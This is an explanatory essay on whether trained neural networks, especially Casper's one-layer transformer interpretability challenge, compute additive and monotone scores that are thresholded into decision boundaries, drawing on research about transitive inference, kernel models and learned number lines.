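# Do neural networks learn monotone rules that combine into decision boundaries?

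## The question and the network that raised it

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, a lender's model might take an applicant's income and years in work and output "approve" or "refuse". With two numerical inputs, every possible case is a point on a plane, and the decision boundary is the line between the points the model approves and those it refuses. In a neural network, this boundary results from training rather than being drawn by a person. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples.

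Working out from a network's finished weights what kind of computation produces the boundary is usually hard. One simple possibility is that the network works like a lender's points card. Applicants get points for income and for years in work, more of either never lowers their score, and the lender compares the total with a pass mark. A person could then write the network's boundary on a sheet of paper and would have some reason to trust it on applicants unlike any in the training set. Another possibility is that the network stores its training answers in compressed form and fills the gaps from nearby cases. The two methods could agree on almost every input, so a high test score would not show which one the network uses.

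### Neurons as thresholds

The points card is a natural guess because of the parts that networks contain. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, it computes max(0, w·x + b). Plotted against that total, the output forms two straight lines, one flat at zero and the other rising with slope 1, according to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*. With several inputs, the bend lies exactly along a hyperplane, according to *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025). For two inputs, a hyperplane is a straight line.

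So the neuron works as a threshold device with a graded output. For example, the neuron max(0, y − 20) gives 0 for every whole number y up to 20, then 1 at 21, 2 at 22 and so on. *Expressiveness of Rectifier Networks* (2015) describes networks that combine many simpler units, which only switch on or off. Each unit cuts the input space in two, and an output unit takes a weighted sum of the results and applies its own threshold, so the whole network can mark out quite complicated shapes.

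Some trained networks have steadily rising and falling parts. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes one with ten parameters that takes two numbers and picks the smaller. The correct decision boundary is the diagonal, where the numbers are equal. ARC proved that in every region of the plane, the difference between the network's two output scores is a positive multiple of one number minus a positive multiple of the other, so it rises with one input and falls with the other. In the regions along the diagonal, the two multiples almost match, and the network errs about once in 13,000 cases.

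### The one-layer transformer

That small network received its inputs as numerical values. The network that raised the present question is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it receives tokens instead. Tokens are symbols from a fixed list, each with its own learned vector, called an embedding. If the tokens are the integers from 0 to 112, 30 and 31 are separate entries on the list. Nothing in the set-up places 30 between 29 and 31, so any numerical order in the embeddings comes from training.

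*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of a transformer that come after the embedding. Each position in the input sequence has a running sum of vectors, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from that sum and adds its result back in. An attention layer moves information between positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, here made of ReLU neurons, then transforms the sum at each position separately. The unembedding, or readout, turns the final vector into one score for each possible answer. A one-layer transformer has one attention layer and one MLP layer.

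Even a transformer this small can learn an exact rule, but the rule may not be monotone. A rule is monotone if its output never falls, or never rises, as one input increases. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113. They worked out its method from the weights. The embedding maps each number to points on circles, as sines and cosines, and the later layers combine these so that the angles add. A sine rises and falls repeatedly as its number increases, so the rule is not monotone.

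### A hidden program

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain neural networks from their weights and activations. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper argues that its researchers too often chose models and tasks that suited their methods, and he wanted a less convenient test than modular addition. In February 2023 he published two small trained networks and invited others to recover the secret programs that had generated their training labels. One was an image classifier, and the other, the challenge network, was a one-layer transformer.

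The network's input is a pair (x, y) of integers from 0 to 112, followed by a third token that never changes. The network gives its answer, 0 or 1, at the third position, so attention has to bring information about x and y there. The embeddings have 128 dimensions, there are eight attention heads (attention mechanisms that run in parallel), and the MLP layer has 1,024 neurons and 262,144 weights. For comparison, the largest AlgZoo network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands, by its own demanding standard, has 32 parameters, and ARC has so far failed to understand one with 432.

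After the contest Casper released the labelling program. It keeps a running total, z, which starts at 0, and goes through these steps:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Compute x to the power 1.5, drop the fraction, take the remainder on division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is now below −3, add 5.5.
5. Give the label 0 if z is negative, and 1 otherwise.

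The inequalities define three edges on the grid of pairs. Rearranging them shows that step 1 adds 3 wherever y is greater than x⁴/40,000, a curve that starts flat and then climbs steeply. Step 2 subtracts 2 wherever y is less than about 24.5 times the fourth root of x, a curve that climbs fast and then flattens. The edge in step 4 is a diagonal line.

Step 3 is different because it depends only on x. It contributes a whole number between −5 and 2 that cycles as x grows. In a plot of the grid with x down the side and y across, this periodic term produces horizontal bars of irregular thickness.

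Working through a few rows, each with one fixed x, shows how the steps interact.

| x | Periodic term | y | Final z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −1 | 0 to 61 | −3 | 0 |
| 40 | −1 | 62 to 64 | −1 | 0 |
| 40 | −1 | 65 to 112 | 2 | 1 |
| 30 | −1 | 0 to 20 | −3 | 0 |
| 30 | −1 | 21 to 57 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | −1 | 58 to 112 | 2 | 1 |
| 16 | −5 | 0 to 1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 16 | −5 | 2 to 48 | 1.5 | 1 |
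| 16 | −5 | 49 to 112 | −2 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 9 | −2 | 1 to 42 | −1 | 0 |
| 9 | −2 | 43 to 112 | 1 | 1 |

The labels in rows 40 and 30 both change from 0 to 1, and the rows differ only in the cutoff, the value of y at which the label changes. For row 40, the steep curve gives exactly 40⁴/40,000 = 64. Because the inequality is strict, the label changes between 64 and 65. For row 30, the curve gives 20.25.

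Row 16 is 1 only for y from 2 to 48, so no single threshold on y can reproduce it. Row 9 is 1 at y = 0, then 0 up to 42, then 1 again. In both rows, the 5.5 from step 4 changes the result for some of the pairs. The diagonal edge sets the cutoff in row 98, which is 1 up to y = 34 and 0 from there on. The edge also crosses row 40 at y = 93 and row 30 at y = 103, but it changes nothing there because z is not below −3. Row 35 is 1 for every y, and row 112 is 0 for every y.

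### What the network got right and wrong

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. Using code largely borrowed from Nanda's work on modular addition, Casper trained the network on half of them and reported 97.27% accuracy on the other half. Over all the pairs, the network is 98.6% accurate and makes roughly 180 mistakes, most of them in the unseen half. One early reader who loaded the network measured 99.7% on the training pairs and 97.5% on the rest.

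The network's mistakes seem to occur only near the curved edges, as Casper observed, while it handles the horizontal bars very well. He called the reason for this interesting and unsolved. Part of the reason may simply be how the pairs were split for training. A typical row has about 56 of its 113 pairs in the training half, which is plenty to show that the row goes from 0 to 1, but not to fix the exact cutoff when the pairs right beside it are in the unseen half. We would therefore expect mistakes near cutoffs under almost any account of how the network works, so their location is weaker evidence than it first appears.

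The bars raise a sharper problem for the points-card idea. Fix y at 30 and let x run from 34 to 41:

| x | 34 | 35 | 36 | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder in step 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Final z | −1 | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −3 | −1 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No edge passes through this strip, so every change comes from the remainder and from whether step 4 adds its 5.5. The label goes up, down, up and down within eight consecutive values of x. Any network that gets these pairs right therefore has an output that is not monotone in x, regardless of how it computes that output.

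The labels are more regular near x = 28, where x to the power 1.5 grows by almost exactly 8 from one row to the next, so the remainder stays the same. Rows 26 to 31 all have remainder 4, and in each the label changes from 0 to 1 as y increases. The first y with label 1 rises with x (12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 24), so the labels in this block depend monotonically on x. A monotone rule for x is therefore possible only within groups of rows like this one, and the network would need some way to tell the groups apart.

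### Two answers and four premises

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn answered that the network had mostly memorised its training labels in compressed form and interpolated the remaining labels. Casper accepted their solution although it did not recover the program. Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, answered that each x supplies the cutoffs for its row, that the network approximately counts in y, and that comparing this count with the cutoffs gives the label.

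For row 40, Goldstein proposed that x contributes a cutoff of 64.5 and y contributes its own value. Subtracting the cutoff from y gives −0.5 at y = 64 and 0.5 at y = 65, and the sign of the result gives the right label for every point in the row. He acknowledged that he had little support for the idea and thought it "probably at least partially wrong".

Put generally, the claim that a network has learned monotone rules which combine into a decision boundary rests on four premises.

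1. **The network scores its inputs separately.** There is a quantity of the form a(x) + b(y), an additive score, in which the contribution of x is the same whatever y is, and the other way round. In Goldstein's example a(40) is −64.5 and b(y) is y.
2. **Each score rises or falls steadily.** As y goes from 0 to 112, b(y) never falls, or never rises. For x the same can hold only over selected rows, as the strip at y = 30 makes plain.
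3. **The scores meet thresholds, and the network combines the results.** One comparison is enough for row 40. Row 16 needs at least two, along with some way of joining "above 1.5" to "below 48.5".
4. **This structure produces the right answers on unseen pairs.** The network gets a new pair right because of the scores and thresholds, and not because it has stored the labels of similar pairs.

One premise can fail while the others hold. For example, a network might add separate scores for x and y and compare the totals with thresholds, but the scores might vary erratically from one token to the next, since the embeddings of 30 and 31 need not be similar. Premises 1 and 3 would then be true and premise 2 false.

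The fourth is the hardest to check from a network's outputs alone. Suppose one network stores a cutoff of 64.5 for row 40, while another stores the labels of the 56 or so training pairs in that row and gives each new pair the label of its nearest neighbour in y. Both will get nearly the whole row right, and any errors the second makes will be next to the cutoff.

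## Separate dependence on each input

The claim's first premise is that the network's score is additive, s(x, y) = a(x) + b(y). On the lender's points card, for example, a fifth year in work earns the same number of points whatever the applicant's income.

To test a score, pick two values of each input and compute

s(x, y) − s(x′, y) − s(x, y′) + s(x′, y′).

If the score is additive, each of a(x), a(x′), b(y) and b(y′) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the result is zero. A nonzero result is an interaction. Conversely, if the result is zero for every choice of inputs, then for any fixed reference pair (x₀, y₀), s(x, y) = s(x, y₀) + s(x₀, y) − s(x₀, y₀), which is a function of x plus a function of y. On the 113 × 113 grid of Casper's challenge network, 112 × 112 = 12,544 checks against one reference pair would be enough to determine whether the score is additive.

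For example, Goldstein's proposed score is y minus the cutoff for the row. The cutoff is 20.5 in row 30 and 64.5 in row 40.

| | Score at y = 10 | Score at y = 50 | Label at y = 10 | Label at y = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 30 | −10.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 40 | −54.5 | −14.5 | 0 | 0 |

The scores pass, since −10.5 + 54.5 − 29.5 − 14.5 = 0. The labels fail, since 0 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −1, but only because the threshold added an interaction to an additive score. So we have to run the test on a score inside the network, before any threshold, because a failure on the final answers is weak evidence that the score isn't additive.

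Labels can still rule out a single additive score with one threshold. In Casper's labelling program, the pairs (16, 10) and (30, 60) have label 1, while (16, 60) and (30, 10) have label 0. With one additive score and one threshold T, the first two scores would have to sum to more than 2T and the other two to 2T or less. But the two sums must be equal because the score is additive. A points-card account of Casper's network therefore needs several scores or several thresholds.

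The opposite of an additive score is a lookup table, in which every pair has its own entry. We can write any score as a(x) + b(y) + t(x, y), where t is the part that a and b don't account for. If t is a conjunctive response, each of its values applies to only one pair, so learning t(16, 10) doesn't help the network predict t(16, 11). But failing the additivity test isn't a sign of memorisation, because some interactions follow general rules. The score x × y is one such rule, though it fails the test almost everywhere, and the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed also relies on products of its inputs' sines and cosines.

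### Additivity that the architecture supplies

A one-layer transformer is additive up to a certain point, whatever it has learned. Each attention head in Casper's network writes a weighted sum into the third position, where the network gives its answer:

p · V(x) + q · V(y) + r · V(third token).

Here V applies fixed matrices to a token's embedding (and its position), and p, q and r are the attention weights. If we freeze these weights at their averages, the sum over all heads is one vector that depends on x, plus one that depends on y, plus a constant. The vector for x is its extended embedding, the token's contribution to the later layer. If no normalisation step rescales the total, each of the 1,024 MLP neurons multiplies it by its own weights, so the input to its ReLU is a number that depends on x, plus one that depends on y, plus a constant.

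With attention frozen, random weights would also give additivity at this point, so finding it is no evidence about what training produced. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) describes the same constraint in a simpler model, where a linear readout from separate symbols can only add up one value per symbol.

Real attention weights vary with the input because a softmax sets them, giving each position a positive number and dividing it by the total. The number for x depends only on x, because the token doing the attending never changes, but the total also includes the number for y. Suppose the third token's number is 2 and each of the others is either 1 (low) or 3 (high). The weight on x is then 1/4 when both are low, 1/2 when only x is high, 1/6 when only y is high and 3/8 when both are high. The test gives 3/8 − 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/4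 = −1/24, a small interaction. If the neurons' inputs stayed additive with the real attention weights in place, that would be a modest finding about the trained network, since it would mostly mean that attention varies little from pair to pair.

Additivity would be more informative after the ReLUs, which create interactions easily. For example, if x and y are each 0 or 1, max(0, x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1, and the test gives 1. The final score of Casper's network, the difference between its outputs for the two answers, comes after 1,024 such neurons. The score can't be additive over the whole grid if the network gets the four pairs above right, but it might be additive within a block such as rows 26 to 31. If it were, and an untrained copy's score were clearly less additive on the same rows, training would be the likely cause.

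This network is guaranteed to score its inputs separately in one place and fails to do so in another. The interesting version of the claim is about what happens between those two places.

### Learning an order from neighbouring pairs

Transitive inference, a task psychologists have long used, can test whether training favours additive scores, because its training data can be fit with or without one. Seven items, A to G, have a hidden order. The learner sees only neighbouring pairs (A over B, B over C and so on) and then must compare items further apart, such as B and E. A lookup table would fit the training pairs perfectly but give no answer for B and E. A learner that gives each item a rank r and answers with the sign of an additive score, here r(B) − r(E), would get every pair right.

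Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, showed that models which represent the two items separately automatically generalise transitively. The training data put the ranks in order, because if A must beat B by 1 and B must beat C by 1, A beats C by 2. The model also becomes more confident as the items get further apart in rank, which psychologists call the symbolic distance effect and have observed in people and animals. Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026), in *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, also use a minimal model, a linear classifier fitted to the task by least squares.

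Lippl and colleagues found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor, determines how models that could also use a lookup table behave. The factor is 0 if the model represents the two items separately and 1 if it represents only whole pairs. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extends the theory to orders with an exception and reports a factor of about 0.15 for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. These values describe networks with random, fixed hidden weights. A comparison with an untrained copy therefore matters, because even an untrained ReLU layer is much closer to additive than to a lookup table.

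With the hidden features fixed, training only sets the readout weights, and many settings fit the training pairs. Gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, a tendency called norm minimisation. A weight on item B helps fit every pair that has B in the same position, while a weight on the pair (A, B) helps fit only that pair. The solution with the smallest sum uses both kinds of weight. Cheng and Lippl show that the score on an unseen pair is exactly the difference between the two items' ranks, and that the model adds a conjunctive response on a trained pair.

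Suppose there are three items and training continues until A over B and B over C both score exactly 1, and let α be the conjunctivity factor. The smallest weights that produce these scores give A over C a score of 2(1 − α)/(1 + α), which is 2 when α is 0, about 1.48 when α is 0.15, and 0 when α is 1. When α is 0.15, the ranks of neighbouring items are about 0.74 apart instead of 1, because the pair weights supply part of each trained score. The unseen comparison is still correct for any α below 1.

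Networks are therefore biased towards additive scores, at least when their internal features stay roughly as they were at the start of training. Researchers call this the kernel regime, and it arises with large initial weights or very wide layers. Small initial weights put a network in the rich regime, where training reshapes the features. This usually improves generalisation, but Lippl and colleagues found that rich networks did poorly at transitive inference. These networks also minimise a norm, but it includes the hidden weights as well, and the resulting local code for the items isn't transitive.

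Networks that learn their own features can still succeed. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports networks that had no obvious transitive structure before training but generalised perfectly, although different networks reached different solutions. In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026), small transformers that saw only neighbouring pairs also generalised to distant ones, and as they did, their embeddings collapsed onto a single line that matched the hidden order. This set-up is closer to Casper's, in which the tokens also start without any order.

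### Order in the weights and order in the context

Where the network gets its information also matters. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers on seven ordered items, each an image of a handwritten character. The training questions covered only neighbouring pairs. In one version, the order stayed the same throughout training, so the network could store it in its weights. In another, every input sequence had a new order and listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers, so the network had to read the order from its context.

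They then ran a principal component analysis on the final layer's activations for every possible pair. This finds the directions along which the activations vary most and each direction's share of the total variation.

| Training | Distant pairs | Accuracy as distance grows | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in the weights | Above chance | Rises | about 41% | about 11% |
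| Order in the context | No transitive inference | No such effect | about 73% | about 4% |
| Order in the context, after practice on linear regression | Above chance | Rises | about 72% | about 9.3% |

In the network that stored the order in its weights, the first component arranged the pairs by signed distance, from G against A at one end to A against G at the other, as it would if it encoded the difference between the two items' ranks. The second component seemed to reflect which item came second.

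The network that read from context had a larger first component, but it separated only the trained pairs and a few involving the end items. Neither component separated F against D from D against F. The network had learned to find the matching pair in its context and copy the answer, which was all that training required. Networks that also trained on distant pairs answered them correctly, so this kind of network can do better. A single dominant direction in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that it has learned ranks. We also have to check what varies along that direction and whether unseen pairs fall in the right places.

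The third row of the table comes from networks that were first trained on linear regression problems given in context. They then made transitive inferences without training on the ordering task. Linear regression gives each item its own number, so training on one additive task seems to have carried over to another.

The same limitation applies to the result for order in the weights. These transformers have attention layers but no MLPs, and each question is a single token made of two image vectors laid end to end. With attention frozen, the output is a linear function of that token, so it's additive across the two images by construction. Training still had to find the right ranks, but the architecture made additive scores easier to learn, so we can't infer from this experiment how strongly a network with ReLUs would tend toward them.

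### What additive scores cannot do

The preference for ranks comes from a more general theorem. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel models whose inputs consist of separate symbols, where the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many symbols they share. A kernel model's score for an input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training cases. An unseen pair (x, y) can share x with some training pairs and y with others, but never both with the same pair. Its score is therefore a constant, plus a total over the training pairs that contain x, plus a total over those that contain y. This score is additive whatever the training labels were.

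So additivity on unseen pairs can also result from the learning method. To test larger networks for it, Lippl and Stachenfeld used regression to fit a number to each symbol (and, for inputs with three symbols, to each combination seen in training), then measured how well sums of these numbers predicted the outputs. They tested three kinds of image network on pictures that combined two or more digits or objects. The sums predicted the outputs very well on unseen combinations, but noticeably less well when the data also included the training cases, as the theorem would suggest. Additive scores can solve all the tasks they tested.

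Even on those tasks, the conjunctive response can cause errors. For example, a kernel model might learn to add two numbers between −4 and 4, each given as a symbol, by training only on pairs that include 0. With a conjunctivity factor of 0.2, the theory predicts that the model will shrink every unseen sum by a third, so it should give 3 + 1 as about 2.67. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, and found similar shrinkage in the image networks. The shrunken score is still additive and doesn't change whether a sum is above zero, but with a threshold at 3 the model would put 3 + 1 on the wrong side of the boundary.

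Kernel models of this kind cannot generalise on some tasks, such as judging whether two items belong to the same hidden group. If the two groups are A, B, C and D, E, F, the answer is yes for A with B and for D with E, but no for A with E and for D with B. These models fail because this is the same crossing pattern that ruled out a single score and threshold for Casper's labels. ReLU networks in the rich regime did learn the task. Their hidden units developed identical weights for items in the same group, so a unit that had learned from A with B and B with C also responded correctly to A with C. Reshaping the features thus helps a network learn groups, although it hurt Lippl and colleagues' networks when the task was to learn an order.

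Casper's network had to handle both, because its cutoffs rise within a block of rows while rows with different remainders behave differently. A kernel model would score unseen pairs additively, so it would put the same row, either 16 or 30, above the other in every column where both pairs are unseen. If row 16 scored higher, the model would make at least one mistake in each such column from 49 to 112. If row 30 scored higher, the same would happen in columns 2 to 20. Both pairs should be unseen in about a quarter of the columns, so we'd expect a kernel model to make at least about five mistakes in these two rows. The real network averages about 1.4 mistakes per row in its unseen half. We don't know how many fall in these particular rows, but the comparison suggests that training reshaped the network's features.

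### Stored ranks and step-by-step inference

Transformers with MLPs also seem to store ranks when the order is familiar. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of making a transitive inference. In geometric inference, the network compares ranks it has already stored, which is easier when the ranks are far apart. In algebraic inference, it works through the given relations one step at a time, so a greater distance means more steps and more chances for error.

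In one study, researchers trained four-layer transformers to reason through many different orders, then fine-tuned them on neighbouring pairs from one fixed order of seven items. Accuracy rose with the distance between two items in this familiar order, but fell with distance for new items whose relations were given in context. Forty human participants showed the same reversal. So did 15 of 18 large language models when asked about familiar facts, such as countries' populations, and made-up facts, such as the heights of named people.

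To check this inside the networks, Russin and colleagues found the direction in the items' representations that encoded the familiar order and erased it at every layer. This cut the transformers' accuracy on the familiar order but left their step-by-step reasoning largely intact. Disabling two attention heads that read the context had the opposite effect. Both results held in Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model in which they disabled 32 of the 4,096 heads.

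This is better evidence for learned ranks than the principal components, because it shows that the networks use the ranks, and because the MLPs in these networks could have built other kinds of score. It doesn't establish that the networks subtract one rank from the other, because another way of comparing them could also fail once the ranks are removed and work better at greater distances. To settle that, one would have to run the interaction test on the networks' output scores.

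The kind of inference a network learned depended on its training data. When Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 orders of the same items, the networks stored ranks if a few orders dominated, relied on step-by-step inference if all were about equally common, and did both in intermediate cases. Casper's network had one fixed set of labels to learn, and its input contained no relations, so only the results on stored orders apply to it.

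## Increasing and decreasing dependence, and the order it assumes

The claim's second premise is that each score is monotone, meaning it either never falls or never rises as its input increases. A monotone score can have flat stretches, so a ReLU neuron such as max(0, y − 20) qualifies.

Mathematicians call a function unate if it is monotone in each input when the others are held fixed, though the direction may differ between inputs. For example, a lender's score that rises with income and falls with debt is unate. So is Goldstein's proposed score on rows 26 to 31 of Casper's grid, which rises with y and falls with x because the cutoff grows from row to row.

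But whether the output increases or decreases with one input can't depend on the value of the other. Casper's labels break this condition, since the label goes from 0 to 1 as y increases in row 30 and from 1 to 0 in row 98. An additive score a(x) + b(y) can't reverse direction between rows, because a(x) adds the same amount to every score in a row. If b increases with y, the score does too in every row, and the network has to reverse the score's effect at some later step to label row 98 correctly.

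### What is monotone, and where

Monotonicity can hold for the network's output, for a score inside the network, or for a score over only part of its range. It's easy to confuse evidence for one of these with evidence for another.

In row 40, the correct output is monotone in y, but the score behind it need not be. Suppose b(y) varies randomly between 0 and 60 for y up to 64, and between 70 and 100 from y = 65 on. Thresholding b at 65 then gives the right label everywhere in the row. In row 16, the score can be y itself, which is monotone, but the label is 1 only for y from 2 to 48, so the output rises and then falls. We therefore can't infer a monotone score from monotone outputs, or rule one out because the outputs aren't monotone.

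Finding that a score is monotone only over selected tokens is much weaker evidence, because this easily happens by accident. By the Erdős–Szekeres theorem, any list of more than 100 different numbers contains at least 11 that, read in order, each rise or each fall from the one before. So if a network gives 113 different scores to the tokens 0 to 112, we can pick out 11 tokens over which the scores are monotone.

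Rows 26 to 31 are a fairer choice, since the labelling program gives us a reason to pick them before we look at the network. Random scores for one neuron would be monotone over those six rows with probability 2/720, or 1 in 360. If we could pick any six consecutive rows after looking, we would have 108 blocks to choose from, and random scores for 1,024 neurons would give about 300 monotone blocks.

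Any sequence can be written as the difference of two sequences that never fall, one adding up its rises and the other adding up its falls. For example, at y = 30, the labels for x from 34 to 38 are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, which is 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 minus 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The claim that a score consists of rising and falling parts is therefore testable only if it limits the number of parts.

### Every score is monotone in some order

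"Rising" also presupposes an order of the inputs, and the tokens in Casper's network come without one. Here are five tokens with invented scores:

| Token | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.1 | −0.4 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The scores go down, up, down and up. But since the numerical order isn't built in, we could equally well list the tokens like this:

| Token | 11 | 13 | 14 | 10 | 12 |
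|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |

Now the score rises at every step. We can sort any set of scores, so both parts of any additive score are monotone if we order each part's inputs by the values it gives them. If a network gives each token a numerical score, that score is always monotone in some order, so we learn nothing more about the network from knowing that such an order exists.

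The claim is more informative if we fix the order of the tokens before looking at their scores. Five tokens can be ordered in 120 ways, and if their scores all differ, only two of those orders make the scores steadily rise or fall. Random scores would be monotone from 10 to 14 only 1 time in 60. For the 113 tokens from 0 to 112, the chance is so small that perfect monotonicity could hardly be an accident.

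An order shared by several neurons would be informative even if it weren't the numerical one. Two neurons with unrelated scores for five tokens would have the same order, or exactly opposite orders, only 1 time in 60. But we shouldn't count each neuron as separate evidence. If the extended embeddings for y all lie on one line, each neuron's score for y is a linear function of position on that line, so every neuron that responds to y has the same order or its reverse. Agreement among 1,024 neurons would then be a single finding about the embeddings.

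The input encoding can also supply the order. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) compares several encodings for a small network that learns addition modulo 113. A one-hot encoding gives each number a vector with a single 1 in a different position, so all the numbers are equally far apart. A binary encoding writes the number in base 2, which preserves some information about order. The network showed grokking with one-hot inputs, meaning it fit its training data long before it generalised, but it improved continuously with binary inputs. As with one-hot inputs, any order among Casper's tokens has to come from the training labels.

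### How much order the labels supply

The labels determine only part of the order of the tokens. In rows 26 to 31, the six cutoffs divide the values of y into seven segments: 0–11, 12–13, 14–15, 16–17, 18–20, 21–23 and 24–112. If a network compares b(y) with one cutoff per row, b has to rise from each segment to the next, but the tokens within a segment can be in any order. The last segment contains 89 tokens, and a network could shuffle all of them without making a mistake in these rows.

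Other rows add more cutoffs, but some neighbouring tokens remain tied. The labelling program gives the columns y = 30 and y = 31 the same label in all 113 rows, so training encourages the network to treat the two tokens alike and provides no information about their order. The columns 64 and 65 differ in just two rows, 40 and 47. We'd therefore expect b(y) to follow the numerical order over long distances but not reliably from one token to the next. If b(y) rose smoothly even between tokens that the labels don't distinguish, the cause would have to be something other than the labels, such as a preference for simple solutions during training.

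Adjacent values of x, by contrast, can have very different rows. Row 35 is 1 for every y, while row 36 is 1 only for y from 42 to 59, so they differ in 95 of 113 columns. A network that gets both rows right has to treat 35 and 36 very differently as values of x, though it can treat them almost identically as values of y. Each token has the same embedding in both roles, but the attention heads can pass on different parts of it from each position. It would therefore not be surprising if this network had an orderly score for y and an erratic one for x.

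### Measuring how monotone a score is

Since we should expect imperfect order, we need a way to measure it. Here is another set of invented scores:

| Token | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Rank of the score | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Best rising fit | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the rank of each score with the rank of its token. If d is the difference between the two ranks and n is the number of tokens, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). It is 1 if the scores rise at every step, −1 if they fall at every step, and around 0 if they have no overall trend. In the example, d is 1 for token 21, −1 for token 22 and 0 for the rest, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

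The share of violated pairs is easier to interpret. Five tokens form ten pairs, and only the pair 21 and 22 is in the wrong order, so the share is 10%. Neither measure accounts for the size of a violation. To measure size, we can find the non-decreasing sequence closest to the scores in squared distance. This sequence replaces 1.1 and 0.8 with their average, 0.95, and leaves the other scores unchanged. The squared errors add up to 0.045, about 1.4% of the scores' total squared variation around their mean (3.3).

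A correlation of 0.9 can arise by chance when there are only a few tokens. A permutation baseline checks for this by shuffling the scores among the tokens and recomputing the correlation. Of the 120 possible orders of five scores, five have a correlation of at least 0.9: the perfectly rising one and the four that swap one neighbouring pair. Five more have a correlation of −0.9 or below, so shuffled scores would give a correlation at least this strong, in one direction or the other, 1 time in 12. With 113 tokens, chance correlations are much smaller. Their standard deviation under shuffling is 1/√112, or about 0.09, so even a correlation of 0.3 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

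With many tokens, a high correlation can hide the errors that matter for a decision boundary. Suppose a score rises from each block of ten numbers to the next but falls within each block, so that 0 to 9 get the scores 9 to 0, 10 to 19 get 19 to 10, and so on up to 99. The rank correlation is 0.98, and only 9% of all pairs are in the wrong order, but 90 of the 99 steps from one number to the next go down. For a row whose label changes between 64 and 65, even the best threshold on this score gets five tokens wrong. The correlation shows that the score tracks size, but a cutoff also needs the numbers near it to be in the correct order.

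If a direction was found by searching, the baseline also has to include that search. A common way to look for a direction in a network's activations along which the tokens are in order is to train a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a quantity from the activations. Casper's network has 113 number tokens and 128-dimensional embeddings. Unless some of the embeddings are linear combinations of the others, a probe with 128 weights can match any 113 values exactly, including a random order. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, had this problem with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, where the probe fitted perfectly at every layer. Fitting a probe on some tokens and testing it on others avoids the problem. So does measuring the scores that the network's own neurons compute, because this requires no fitting. The roughly monotone curves in Casper's network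 need this kind of check too.

### Number lines in trained networks

Earlier work found several networks that did learn the numerical order. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) studied a toy model that adds two numbers by summing their embeddings and passing the result through a small network called a decoder. Suppose the training data contain both 0 + 2 and 1 + 1, which have the same answer. If the decoder gives different outputs for different embedding sums, a model that fits the data must have E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁, where Eₖ is the embedding of k. This puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂. Likewise, 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 put E₂ halfway between E₁ and E₃.

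With enough of these equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line, though its position, direction and scale remain free. The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 different sums, and Liu and colleagues predicted that the line would emerge once the training data included about 40% of these sums, or 22. Their experiments matched this prediction. The model then gets unseen sums right because they land on the same points as sums it has seen.

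Here training clearly puts unordered tokens in order. But the model adds its embeddings by design, and its labels are exact sums, which give equations. Casper's labels indicate only which side of a boundary a pair lies on, so they give inequalities, which many arrangements of the tokens satisfy. The shape of the embeddings also depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, the embeddings formed a circle.

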